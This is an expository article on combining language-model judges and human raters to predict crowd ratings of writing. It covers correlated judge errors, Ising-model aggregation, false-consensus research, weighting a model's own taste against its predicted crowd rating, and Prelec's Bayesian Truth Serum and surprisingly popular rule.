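*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two chatbot responses 91 to 93% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors correlated at 0.56, even though different companies built them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges.

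| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

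A panel with a higher effective number isn't necessarily more accurate. On RewardBench, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, because the small models in the mixed panel were much less accurate. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

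Choosing models from different companies may also help less than expected. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but in Kohli's panel the gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

Which judges are on the panel matters more when they are rating AI-written work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four model families and found that each favoured its own family's outputs by 3 to 8 percentage points. Compared with using a panel balanced across families, changing the panel's composition changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons.

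There is less evidence about creative work. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used five judges to score creativity so that one judge's quirks wouldn't decide the result. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, also recommends using judges from several companies. But in that study, individual model judges' rankings typically had a correlation of no more than 0.35 with human panels' rankings. If such judges' scores had a correlation of 0.7 with one another, averaging any number of them would raise a correlation of 0.35 with human panels to at most 0.42.

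### Adding people to the panel

Individual people are often less accurate than individual models, but people's mistakes are more varied. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared 18 models with people who had judged the same news headlines. The task was to spot headlines the researchers had altered by swapping groups such as men and women.

Their measure of similarity, the Q-statistic, counts how often two judges are right or wrong on the same items:

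Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁).

N₁₁ is the number of headlines both judges got right, N₀₀ the number both got wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers only one got right. Q averaged 0.855 among models, 0.387 among people and 0.548 in mixed groups. For judges this accurate, these Q values correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.56 among models and 0.20 among people, so eight models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges and eight people to about 3.3.

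The researchers then combined groups of eight by taking a simple average, giving each member a fixed weight, or letting the weights vary with the headline's topic (age, ethnicity or gender).

| Group of eight | Simple average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and models chosen at random | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
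| Strongest models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Mixed groups did best, but mainly when the researchers learned the weights from headlines with known answers. GPT-4o alone scored 72.1%, better than any simple average.

On questions of taste, people from the intended audience have a further advantage, because each person's score is a sample of the crowd's ratings. Suppose a model judge is as accurate as the average of five readers. If readers' deviations from the crowd rating are independent of the model's errors, combining the model with five actual readers, using the right weights, is as accurate as averaging ten readers. Adding a second model judge of the same quality instead of the five readers, with c = 0.6, would only match the accuracy of about six.

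### Weighting judges that share errors

A simple average gives near-duplicate judges too much influence. Suppose two of three equally accurate judges are copies of each other and the third is independent. The copies get two-thirds of the weight, and the effective number of independent judges is 1.8. Halving each copy's weight relative to the third judge's raises that number to 2.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate this kind of dependence from yes-or-no votes, without needing to know any correct answers. In an Ising model, each judge has a tendency to vote yes, h, and each pair of judges has a coupling, W. If J is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

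exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum covers each pair once. A positive coupling means that two judges vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would explain. The tendencies depend on the item's true label, and in the fuller version of the model the couplings do too.

The method starts with guesses about the labels and fits the tendencies and couplings to the votes. It then uses the fitted model to revise the probability of each label and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

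A constructed example shows how much dependence between judges can matter. Two judges usually vote alike, and a third rarely votes yes when either of them does. On one item, the third judge and one of the pair vote yes, while the other votes no. A method that is given every judge's individual tendencies but assumes they vote independently puts the probability that the label is yes at 97%. The correct figure is 4%, because this combination of votes is about 25 times rarer when the label is yes than when it is no.

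With ten real judge models, the fuller version of the method also did better than voting. The toxicity test is the closest to predicting majority opinion, because a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters said so. The method was 79% accurate on this test, compared with 69% for both a simple majority vote and a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent. It learned from up to 3,000 unlabelled comments.

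Kohli was more pessimistic. Two standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can raise the panel's roughly 2.2 effective votes to three. This conclusion is too strong, because the effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average, and the pattern of agreement between judges can contain information that such an average discards. Kohli also didn't test an Ising model.

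Balasubramanian and colleagues also suggest that similarity between judges from the same model family matters more when the criteria are subjective, but the evidence for this is thin. The largest family effect came from a test of whether news summaries contained factual errors, which is a mostly objective criterion. Even in that test, the two DeepSeek models were less strongly coupled than the average pair from different families.

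Comparing the judges' votes with each other can't expose an error that every judge shares. If all the judges overrate long stories, they can agree as closely as accurate judges would, so finding the error requires human ratings.

### What labelled ratings add

A developer can use a sample of human-rated items to measure each judge's accuracy, find errors the judges share and rescale the panel's scores to match the human ratings. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose between a plain majority vote and three alternatives designed for different patterns of error. This procedure selected the plain vote on all eight datasets of factual claims.

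In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that developers with labelled data should keep their weak judges. If a developer reverses the verdicts of a judge that is right only 30% of the time, that judge becomes as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. On four benchmarks with known answers, using every judge usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate few. The method began to work well with about 30 labels.

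However, those results look too good. On one benchmark, the combined votes of 38 judges picked the right answer 74% of the time before calibration. The reported loss implies that, after calibration, the method typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. Calibration of this kind only rescales the panel's probabilities, so it shouldn't be able to turn so many wrong verdicts into right ones. This could happen if nearly all the correct answers had the same label, which the calibration could learn without using the judges. The figure of 30 labels is therefore a poor guide for other tasks.

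Sampling error is a more dependable guide to how many labels are needed. The standard error of a judge's accuracy is about 8 percentage points with 30 labelled items and about 5 with 100. With 100 items, the standard error of a single error correlation is roughly 0.1, and ten judges have 45 such correlations. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges, which needs only the average correlation, stabilised at about 200 items. A few hundred labels can therefore support an overall correction and an estimate of average dependence, but separate adjustments for every pair of judges would mostly fit noise. For stories or jokes, each label must also average ratings from enough readers to be reliable, so 200 items with ten readers each would take 2,000 ratings.

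## Weighing a model's own judgement against its estimate of the majority

Besides averaging several models' scores, a developer can combine one model's own judgement with its prediction of the crowd's rating. In the essay contest the prediction was more accurate, but a less accurate score can still improve a more accurate one if it contains information the other lacks. Psychologists have long studied how much weight to give one's own judgement, because people also use their own opinions as evidence of what others think, which psychologists call projection.

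### False consensus

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who refused would still get their course credit. Sixty per cent agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

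The false consensus effect is people's tendency to think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. People can show this effect without believing that they are in the majority. For example, a tightrope walker may know that the hobby is rare but still think it is less rare than other people do.

The gap was smaller for tastes. Another 80 students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many college students fitted each description. Those who preferred Italian films to French ones thought that 52% of students did too, while those who preferred French films thought that 43% preferred Italian ones. The gap averaged 6 percentage points across five such preferences, and it was very slightly reversed for the choice between basketball and football.

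If two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one of them must be wrong. For the sandwich board, the wrong estimate came from the students who refused, and it was 27 points too low. Ross and colleagues saw the pattern as a bias, but a wrong estimate can still be the best one available to a person with little information.

### The case for projection

Suppose a reader has no idea how popular a story is, so that every share of likers from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The expected share is then 1/2. The reader now reads the story and likes it. For a random member of the audience, this is a sample of one, and it is more likely to occur if the story is popular. Bayes's rule gives the expected share after k likes in n random observations as

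(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A reader whose only evidence is their own reaction should raise the expected share of readers who like the story from 1/2 to 2/3 if they like it, and lower it to 1/3 if they dislike it.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) describes how the psychologist Robyn Dawes used this argument in 1989 to defend the Stanford students. Two people who reason perfectly from different samples will reach different estimates, and the students' averages of 62% and 33% are close to the 67% and 33% that the formula gives. Dawes (1999) restated the argument in terms of correlation. Any given person is more likely to give a common response than a rare one, and since correlation is symmetric, one person's response is also evidence of how common it is.

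The size of the adjustment depends on what the reader already knows. If prior knowledge is worth N observations, half of them likes, a liker should expect a share of

(N/2 + 1) / (N + 1),

and a liker and a disliker should differ by 1/(N + 1). The uniform prior is worth two observations, which gives 2/3 and a gap of 33 points. A prior worth 40 observations gives 21/41, or 51.2%, and a gap of only 2.4 points. An experienced editor who has watched dozens of similar stories succeed or fail should therefore hardly move when one more story happens to please.

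On this view, the 29-point gap for the sandwich board is reasonable only for students who knew almost nothing about their peers' willingness to look silly. The 6-point gap for tastes would be reasonable for people whose knowledge was worth about 16 observations. Nobody measured what the students knew, so we can't tell from either gap whether they reasoned well.

Projection also helps people to rank items. Krueger and Clement imagine four film actors, two of whom 70% of filmgoers like and two of whom only 30% like. If liking one actor is independent of liking another, the likes and dislikes of 65% of filmgoers will correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and those of only 8% will correlate negatively. The rest have a correlation of zero, or like or dislike all four. A filmgoer who assumes their favourites are the popular ones will usually be closer to the truth than one who guesses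 at random.

### Too much projection and too little

Whether people project their own attitudes onto others too much depends on whom they are predicting. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had graduate students predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow student or their own spouse, and calculated how much weight each person should have given their own attitudes. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate by relying more on their own attitudes.

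The last result is surprising because many of these people already overestimated how much others agreed with them. Hoch argues that they were poor at finding other information about the target and using it consistently. Their own attitudes were imperfect predictors, but more accurate than the stereotypes they mixed in.

Krueger and Clement found both the bias and the benefit in the same people. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree, then compared the estimates with national figures. To separate the bias from reasonable inference, they tested whether students' estimates were too high specifically for the statements they agreed with, which would show that they were projecting too much. The correlation between agreement and error averaged 0.16, and it did not fall when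 the researchers warned students about the bias, showed them the true percentage after every estimate, or did both.

Yet without projection, the students' estimates would have had almost no accuracy. The estimates correlated with the true percentages at 0.07, and this fell to 0.01 after the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Those answers correlated with the true percentages at 0.18, so a student's "agree" or "disagree" predicted public opinion better than the same student's estimate of it. Students with unusual opinions projected as much as students with typical ones, which suggests that students did not know how typical their opinions were.

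Two further experiments tested whether better evidence would stop people from projecting their own views onto others. In one, 97 students learned how a randomly chosen person had answered a question before giving a final estimate of how many people would agree. That person's answer should have counted as much as the students' own, but their own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the other person's by fewer than 10.

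In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and learned that 1, then 3, then 20 participants met at random had all agreed to wear the sign. After 20 agreements, the students' own preference should have changed their estimate of the share of people who would agree by less than 5 points. But students who would have worn the sign estimated 67%, about 15 points higher than the 52% estimated by those who would have refused. Both estimates were far below the 95% that Bayes's rule gives after 20 agreements out of 20. The students also underestimated the share of blue chips in an urn after drawing 20 blue ones, but their estimate of 84% was closer to the correct figure.

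The wording of the question also affects how much people project. According to *Support Models of Social Projection*, people project partly because they give too little weight to options they dislike when a question lumps those options together. Projection fell substantially when the researchers listed the disliked options separately.

When people know a lot about a group, their estimates of its choices can be much more accurate than predictions based on their own preferences. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2016) compared poll questions about whom respondents would vote for and who they thought would win. The second question consistently gave better forecasts, and according to the abstract, voters answered it as if they had polled twenty of their friends. In an LSE analysis (2014) of the last 100 days before each of seven US presidential elections, forecasts from expectations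 had, on average, less than half the error of forecasts from voting intentions.

The students who predicted answers to a personality questionnaire had no polls to consult and had probably never discussed most of the statements with anyone, whereas voters constantly hear about other people's politics. As the LSE article points out, a respondent's expectation also already includes their own vote, so adding the vote to the expectation would partly count the same information twice.

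### Whether a model's taste is evidence

The Bayesian argument assumes that the person projecting their taste onto an audience is a random member of it. Random selection ensures that, on average, this person is more likely to like a popular story than an unpopular one. A language model isn't a member of any audience, and it could in principle prefer exactly the stories that readers dislike. We therefore need data to determine whether its taste is evidence of what readers like.

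A model's own judgement can be worth more than one reader's rating. If it correlates at 0.70 with the long-run crowd rating and the inter-rater correlation is 0.25, it is worth about three readers by the formula for rater equivalence. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* suggests a plausible reason why a model may do better than one person: developers train models to reflect people's combined preferences, while an individual's ratings contain quirks. But the equivalence to three readers holds only on average over many stories. A model that overrates long stories will overrate all of them, while three new readers drawn for each story would not.

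The same opinion can be good evidence about one audience and poor evidence about another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested this on summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. Its method uses other people's ratings, language models' scores, or both to predict the ratings of a person whose scores it was not given.

| Whose ratings it predicted | Other people's ratings only | Model scores only | Both |
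|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 43.7% | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 69.1% | Lower than both together | Lower than people's ratings only |

Adding the models' scores improved predictions for experts by more than 20 percentage points but made predictions for crowdworkers worse. Part of the improvement came from a weak starting point, because crowdworkers' opinions dominated the human ratings. The result for crowdworkers is more useful as a warning, because a developer who had compared the models' scores only with experts' ratings would have wrongly given those scores weight when predicting crowdworkers' ratings.

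Psychologists disagree about how people predict the choices of groups they don't belong to. *Conditional Projection* (Orhun and Urminsky, 2013) sets out three theories. If people treat their own choices as statistical evidence, those choices should influence their predictions about outsiders, but less than their predictions about their own group. If people use themselves as a starting point only for groups they belong to, their own choices should not influence their predictions about outsiders at all. If people want to feel different from outsiders, they should expect outsiders to choose the opposite of what they chose themselves.

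Orhun and Urminsky found in their own experiments that, before the 2008 US election, Barack Obama's supporters who liked him more also thought that John McCain's supporters liked McCain more. They were projecting the strength of their feelings onto people who supported the other candidate.

The statistical theory is the useful one for a model because, under it, the value of an opinion depends on the audience. A developer with some human ratings can measure that value directly.

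### The weight on own judgement

Let S be the model's own judgement of an item, M its predicted crowd rating and Y the true crowd rating, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across items. Let r_S and r_M be the correlations of S and M with Y, and r_SM the correlation between S and M. The aim is to find the weights a and b that minimize the average squared error of aS + bM as a prediction of Y.

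The average squared error is

1 + a² + b² + 2ab·r_SM − 2a·r_S − 2b·r_M.

Setting its slope with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

a + b·r_SM = r_S
a·r_SM + b = r_M.

Multiplying the second equation by r_SM and subtracting it from the first removes b, so the weight on own judgement is

a = (r_S − r_M·r_SM) / (1 − r_SM²).

The weight on the predicted crowd rating has the same form with r_S and r_M exchanged. The correlation of the best mixture with the true crowd rating is the square root of a·r_S + b·r_M. A plain average of the two rescaled scores has a correlation of

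(r_S + r_M) / √(2(1 + r_SM)).

The numerator of a shows when the model's own judgement helps. If S were related to readers' ratings only through what it shares with M, its correlation with those ratings would be r_M·r_SM. The model's own judgement gets a positive weight only if its actual correlation with the ratings is higher than that.

Take r_S = 0.70 and r_M = 0.80. The table shows what happens as the two scores become more alike.

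| Correlation between the two scores | Weight on own judgement | Weight on predicted crowd rating | Best mixture | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | −0.62 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A plain average of the model's own score and its predicted crowd rating beats the predicted rating alone only if the two correlate below about 0.76. If they correlate at 0.6, the best mixture reaches 0.85, and a plain average gets most of the gain without any fitting. At 0.9, the best mixture is hardly better than the predicted rating alone, and a plain average is clearly worse.

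The model's own judgement has a negative weight even though it correlates with readers' ratings at 0.70. This can happen if the model's predictions of the crowd rating tend to adjust too little for the difference between its judgement and readers'. If two stories have the same predicted crowd rating, the one the model itself rates higher will then probably do slightly worse than predicted. Subtracting a little of the model's own judgement corrects for this.

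The best mixture improves again at 0.95, but a developer should be wary of relying on that improvement. It comes from magnifying a small difference between two nearly identical scores, which also magnifies any random noise in them.

The formula gives very different weights for Krueger and Clement's students. Their own answers correlated with the public's at 0.18 and their estimates at 0.07, while their answers and estimates correlated with each other at 0.35. The resulting weights are about 0.18 for a student's own answer and 0.01 for the estimate. The correlations are averages across students, so these weights are approximate, but they suggest that a pollster should have used only the students' own answers.

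A weak score with different errors can therefore be more useful than a second strong one. Li and colleagues found the same in a study of 32 judge models. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of the top six with models ranked 15th or lower, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

A model's own judgement is most likely to help when its prediction of the majority's view is based on a false idea of the audience. In the essay contest, Opus's predictions leaned towards stereotypically masculine essays, but its own judgements showed no detectable lean. Averaging the two would have roughly halved the lean in the predictions.

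### Fitting the weights

To find the weights, a developer needs items with human ratings and two model scores, the model's own judgement and its predicted crowd rating. The developer rescales the two scores, fits a linear regression of the human ratings on them, and tests the fitted mixture on items not used in the fitting. With few items, it is more efficient to split them into, say, ten groups and predict each group with weights fitted on the other nine. The mixture has to predict the human ratings better than both the predicted crowd rating alone and the plain average of the two scores, on the same items.

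If the noise in human ratings is independent of the model's scores, using a small panel's average instead of the long-run crowd rating lowers r_S and r_M by the same factor. Both weights then shrink in proportion, so the mixture's ranking doesn't change. The noise does make the weights harder to estimate.

The standard error of each fitted weight is approximately

√((1 − R²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r_SM²))),

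where R is the correlation of the best mixture with the ratings and n is the number of items. With 57 items, as in the essay contest, the standard error in the example is 0.09 if the two scores correlate at 0.6, so a true weight of 0.34 would stand out. If they correlate at 0.9 the standard error doubles to 0.19, which is larger than the true weight of −0.11. The developer could easily fit a positive weight and conclude that own judgement helps.

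Errors in the weights lower the squared correlation of the fitted mixture by about (1 − R²)/n on average. This estimate can be used to calculate how many rated items are needed to make fitting the weights worthwhile.

| Correlation between the two scores | Best simple rule | Items needed to beat it, exact ratings | Items needed, ten readers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Plain average | About 23 | About 50 |
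| 0.90 | Predicted crowd rating alone | About 170 | About 310 |

The last column assumes an inter-rater correlation of 0.25. With these numbers of items, fitting only breaks even on average, so a developer would want more before trusting the fitted weights. In both cases, even perfect weights would raise the correlation by less than 0.01 over the best simple rule.

Forecasters have long faced this trade-off. *Combining forecasts* (2014) cites a 1989 review of more than 200 papers that recommended equal weights as the benchmark for more complicated methods. *The PollyVote forecast for the 2016 American presidential election* (2016) states that a simple average will generally beat estimated weights when there are many forecasts to combine and the best weights are nearly equal. A mixture of S and M has only two components, and the best weights can be far from equal, so the case for equal weights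 applies only when the two scores are about equally accurate or not too similar.

With a few dozen rated items, the sensible choice is between the plain average of the two scores and the predicted crowd rating alone. The choice depends largely on the correlation between the two scores. A developer can measure that correlation on hundreds of stories without human ratings, and needs the rated items only to estimate r_S and r_M roughly.

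The ratings must also come from the audience in question. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes a system that learns to combine several judge models' scores, but its training ratings come from language models simulating different people. Weights learned from these ratings suit the simulated raters and may be wrong for real ones, especially if the simulated raters share the judges' preferences.

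### Second answers from another standpoint

Psychologists have tested a similar mixture on questions of fact. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) asked Japanese adults questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants gave their own answer, then estimated how people in general would answer, and the researchers averaged the two.

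The average was more accurate than the first answer for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. In the smaller experiment, the typical error fell from about 23 percentage points to 21, and the method did better than both answering twice and a technique in which people first list reasons why they might be wrong. In the larger experiment, it did only marginally better than answering twice and did not clearly differ from the other technique.

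Averaging one person's two answers was no more accurate than averaging two people's own answers. Asking for four estimates of public opinion instead of one did not improve accuracy further, partly because the average of the four stayed closer to the person's own answer.

Fujisaki and colleagues' result shows that changing standpoint can produce usefully different errors, but not that adding one's own taste improves an estimate of other people's. Their result applies to questions such as the percentage of airports, where estimating the public's opinion is another way to estimate a fact. When the task is to predict a crowd rating, the second answer, which estimates the public's opinion, already addresses the question directly, so there must be a reason to average in the person's own judgement.

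A different standpoint can also make an average worse. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) asked people to answer again as a friend with very different views would. In two experiments with about 1,200 people each, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for people who just guessed again. The two answers also fell on opposite sides of the truth about twice as often.

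This variety helped on hard questions, where first answers were far from the truth, but hurt on easy ones, where they were already close. A low r_SM is useful only if the second answer is still informative. Telling a model to answer as someone who disagrees with it would lower r_SM, but it might lower the answer's accuracy even more.

The opposite problem occurs when the second answer barely differs from the first. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, had people estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging a person's own repeated estimates improved accuracy among untrained people. After a dozen practice rounds with feedback, people became much more accurate but also so consistent that averaging their own estimates no longer helped, although averaging different people's estimates still did. Like the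 trained participants, a capable model that gives nearly the same score under both prompts would gain little from averaging its own scores.

The closest study on subjective work is *Rate it again* (2019). Expert judges graded many college applicants' essays twice, a week apart. Averaging a judge's two grades improved accuracy, but less than averaging two judges' grades did. The judges gave their own opinion both times, and nobody asked them to predict other people's grades.

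No published study appears to have combined a person's or model's own judgement of subjective work with the same rater's prediction of the crowd's rating, then checked the result against real ratings. The essay-contest post had both kinds of score but did not report a combination. Its correlations were 0.76 for own judgement and 0.82 for predictions, so a plain average would beat the predictions alone if the two sets of scores had a correlation with each other below about 0.86. With the best weighting, including own judgement would help if that correlation were below about 0.93.

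Checking this on the existing contest scores would be easy, but 57 essays are too few for a convincing answer. In the worked example with r_SM = 0.6, averaging raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. A study would need about 340 items to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more if the human ratings were noisy.

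## Scoring methods that ask each judge to predict the others

A developer can look at the gap between judges' own answers and their predictions of other people's answers, instead of averaging the two. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, used this gap to reward people for giving honest opinions. Prelec and two colleagues later used it to find the correct answers to questions that most people get wrong. Neither method needs an answer key, which is why researchers have tried both on language models. But the second method is designed to overrule a mistaken majority, so it can make predictions worse when the developer wants to predict the majority's taste.

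### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec called the 2004 method the Bayesian Truth Serum. It suits surveys where nobody can check the answers, such as whether people liked a film. Each judge gives an answer and a second-order prediction, which is an estimate of how the whole group will answer. The judge then receives a score with two parts. The information score is

log(x / y),

where x is the share of the group that gave the same answer as the judge, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The score is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is

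Σ x_k log(p_k / x_k),

where x_k is the actual share for answer k and p_k is the judge's own prediction of it. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose five readers say whether they liked a story and predict what share of the group will say they liked it. Three liked it and predict 80%, and two disliked it and predict 70%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 75.8% for "liked" and 23.5% for "disliked". The actual shares are 60% and 40%, so "liked" is less common than predicted and "disliked" is more common.

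| | Each reader who liked it | Each reader who disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| Prediction score | −0.105 | −0.023 |
| Total | −0.339 | 0.508 |

When the two parts have equal weight, the five totals add up to zero apart from rounding, so the readers who disliked the story gain what the others lose.

Honest answers have higher expected scores because people project their own opinions onto others. By Bayes's rule for a sample of one, a reader who likes a story and knows nothing else about its popularity expects 67% of a large audience to like it. The reader also expects those who like it to predict 67% and the rest to predict 33%, for an average prediction of 56%. "Liked" should therefore turn out more common than predicted, and "disliked" less common. The reader's expected information score is 0.14 for the honest answer and −0.63 for the opposite one.

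The "truth" in the method's name is a person's real opinion, however unusual. The method could encourage readers to admit that they disliked a prestigious novel, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists artistic judgements among its applications. The score only gives people a reason to answer honestly, so a developer who wants the crowd rating would still get it by counting the answers. The score gives a language model no incentive unless the developer trains the model on it.

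### The surprisingly popular rule

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) later proposed a rule for picking one answer for the whole group. It chooses the answer whose actual share of votes is higher than the judges predicted on average.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who vote yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and most of those who vote no know they are in the minority, so both groups predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower, which makes the correct answer, "no", "surprisingly popular", meaning more popular than predicted.

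To see why this works, suppose that 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real. Someone who gives a probability q to Philadelphia being the capital should predict a yes share of

90q + 60(1 − q) per cent.

This is above 60% for every q greater than zero. The actual share of yes votes is 60%, so it is below the average prediction even though yes is the majority answer.

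Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict other people's answers. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two constructed questions, one modelled on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, but the correct answers differ.

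| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In tests on people, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was largest, at 48%, for state capitals, where every item named the state's largest city, which people can mistake for the capital, as they do with Philadelphia. For general knowledge it was only 14%, because people usually predicted a fairly even split, which left few chances for the rule to overturn a majority.

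### What the rule assumes

The proof that the rule finds the best answer rests on several assumptions:

- The question has a correct answer, and the judges' evidence bears on it.
- Each answer is more common when it is correct than when it is wrong.
- The judges know how common each answer would be in either case, and they start from the same prior probabilities.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's evidence is independent of another's.
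- The judges vote for the answer they think more likely and predict the votes honestly.
- The group is very large.

The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives an example in which 80% of people receive evidence for answer A when A is correct, and 70% still receive it when B is correct. The majority votes for A either way. When B is correct, the rule can recover it because the 70% who vote for A are fewer than people expect.

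Judges who find the prediction too hard and guess an even split do little damage. Their guesses move the result towards the majority's choice. A dishonest judge can do more damage by predicting that very few others will choose a favourite answer, which makes it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Truth Serum's payments, since a false prediction lowers the judge's prediction score.

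Even when every assumption holds, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the group's evidence. It can't correct evidence that misleads everyone.

### When the majority's taste is the target

If the question is whether most readers like a story, the majority's opinion is the correct answer. The only possible error is in measuring that opinion, for example because too few readers voted. Applying the rule here would give the answer to a different question.

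Suppose all readers share experience worth N earlier reactions to similar stories, a share m of which were likes. Readers who like the new story should predict that a share (Nm + 1)/(N + 1) will like it, and readers who dislike it should predict Nm/(N + 1). If w is the share who actually like it, the average prediction is

(Nm + w) / (N + 1).

The actual share is above this average exactly when w is greater than m. So for a taste question, the rule detects whether a story is more popular than readers expected. It contradicts majority opinion whenever the actual share lies between 50% and the share readers expected.

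The five readers' predictions of 80% and 70% are consistent with prior experience equivalent to seeing nine reactions, seven of them likes. They expected 78% of people to like the story, but only 60% of the five did, so the rule picks "disliked". Someone forecasting the opinion of a larger audience should instead add the three likes in five votes to the seven in nine. The total is 10 likes in 14, or 71%, which predicts that most people will like the story.

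The surprisingly popular rule subtracts the crowd rating that readers predicted from their actual vote, so the prediction always has a weight of −1. The best forecast of what a crowd will like normally gives that prediction a positive weight, because it reflects the readers' experience with similar stories.

An editor looking for overlooked writers may still be interested in which stories are more popular than expected. But that also depends on the writer's reputation. A famous writer's story that 70% of readers like would fail if they expected 80% to like it, while an unknown writer's story that 30% like could pass if readers expected fewer.

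### A discerning minority

The rule is better suited to an editor who wants quality rather than popularity. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panel decisions about artistic merit. In an article on PsyPost, Seung calls the rule "elitist" in the sense that it looks for expert knowledge, but still democratic because nobody decides in advance who the experts are.

For example, 30% of readers might admire a difficult story because they notice how carefully it is built. They know that most people will miss this, so they predict that 30% will call the story good. The other readers don't see the story's merit and predict 10%. The average prediction is 16%, which is below the actual 30%, so "good" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

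But the same numbers could come from a story full of chess jokes. The 30% who play chess enjoy it and know that others won't, while the rest can't imagine anyone enjoying it. The votes and predictions don't distinguish careful readers from chess players. The rule identifies a minority that is larger than people expected, and the editor needs some other reason to think that this minority has better taste. Expert ratings, or evidence that readers still value a story years later, could provide that reason.

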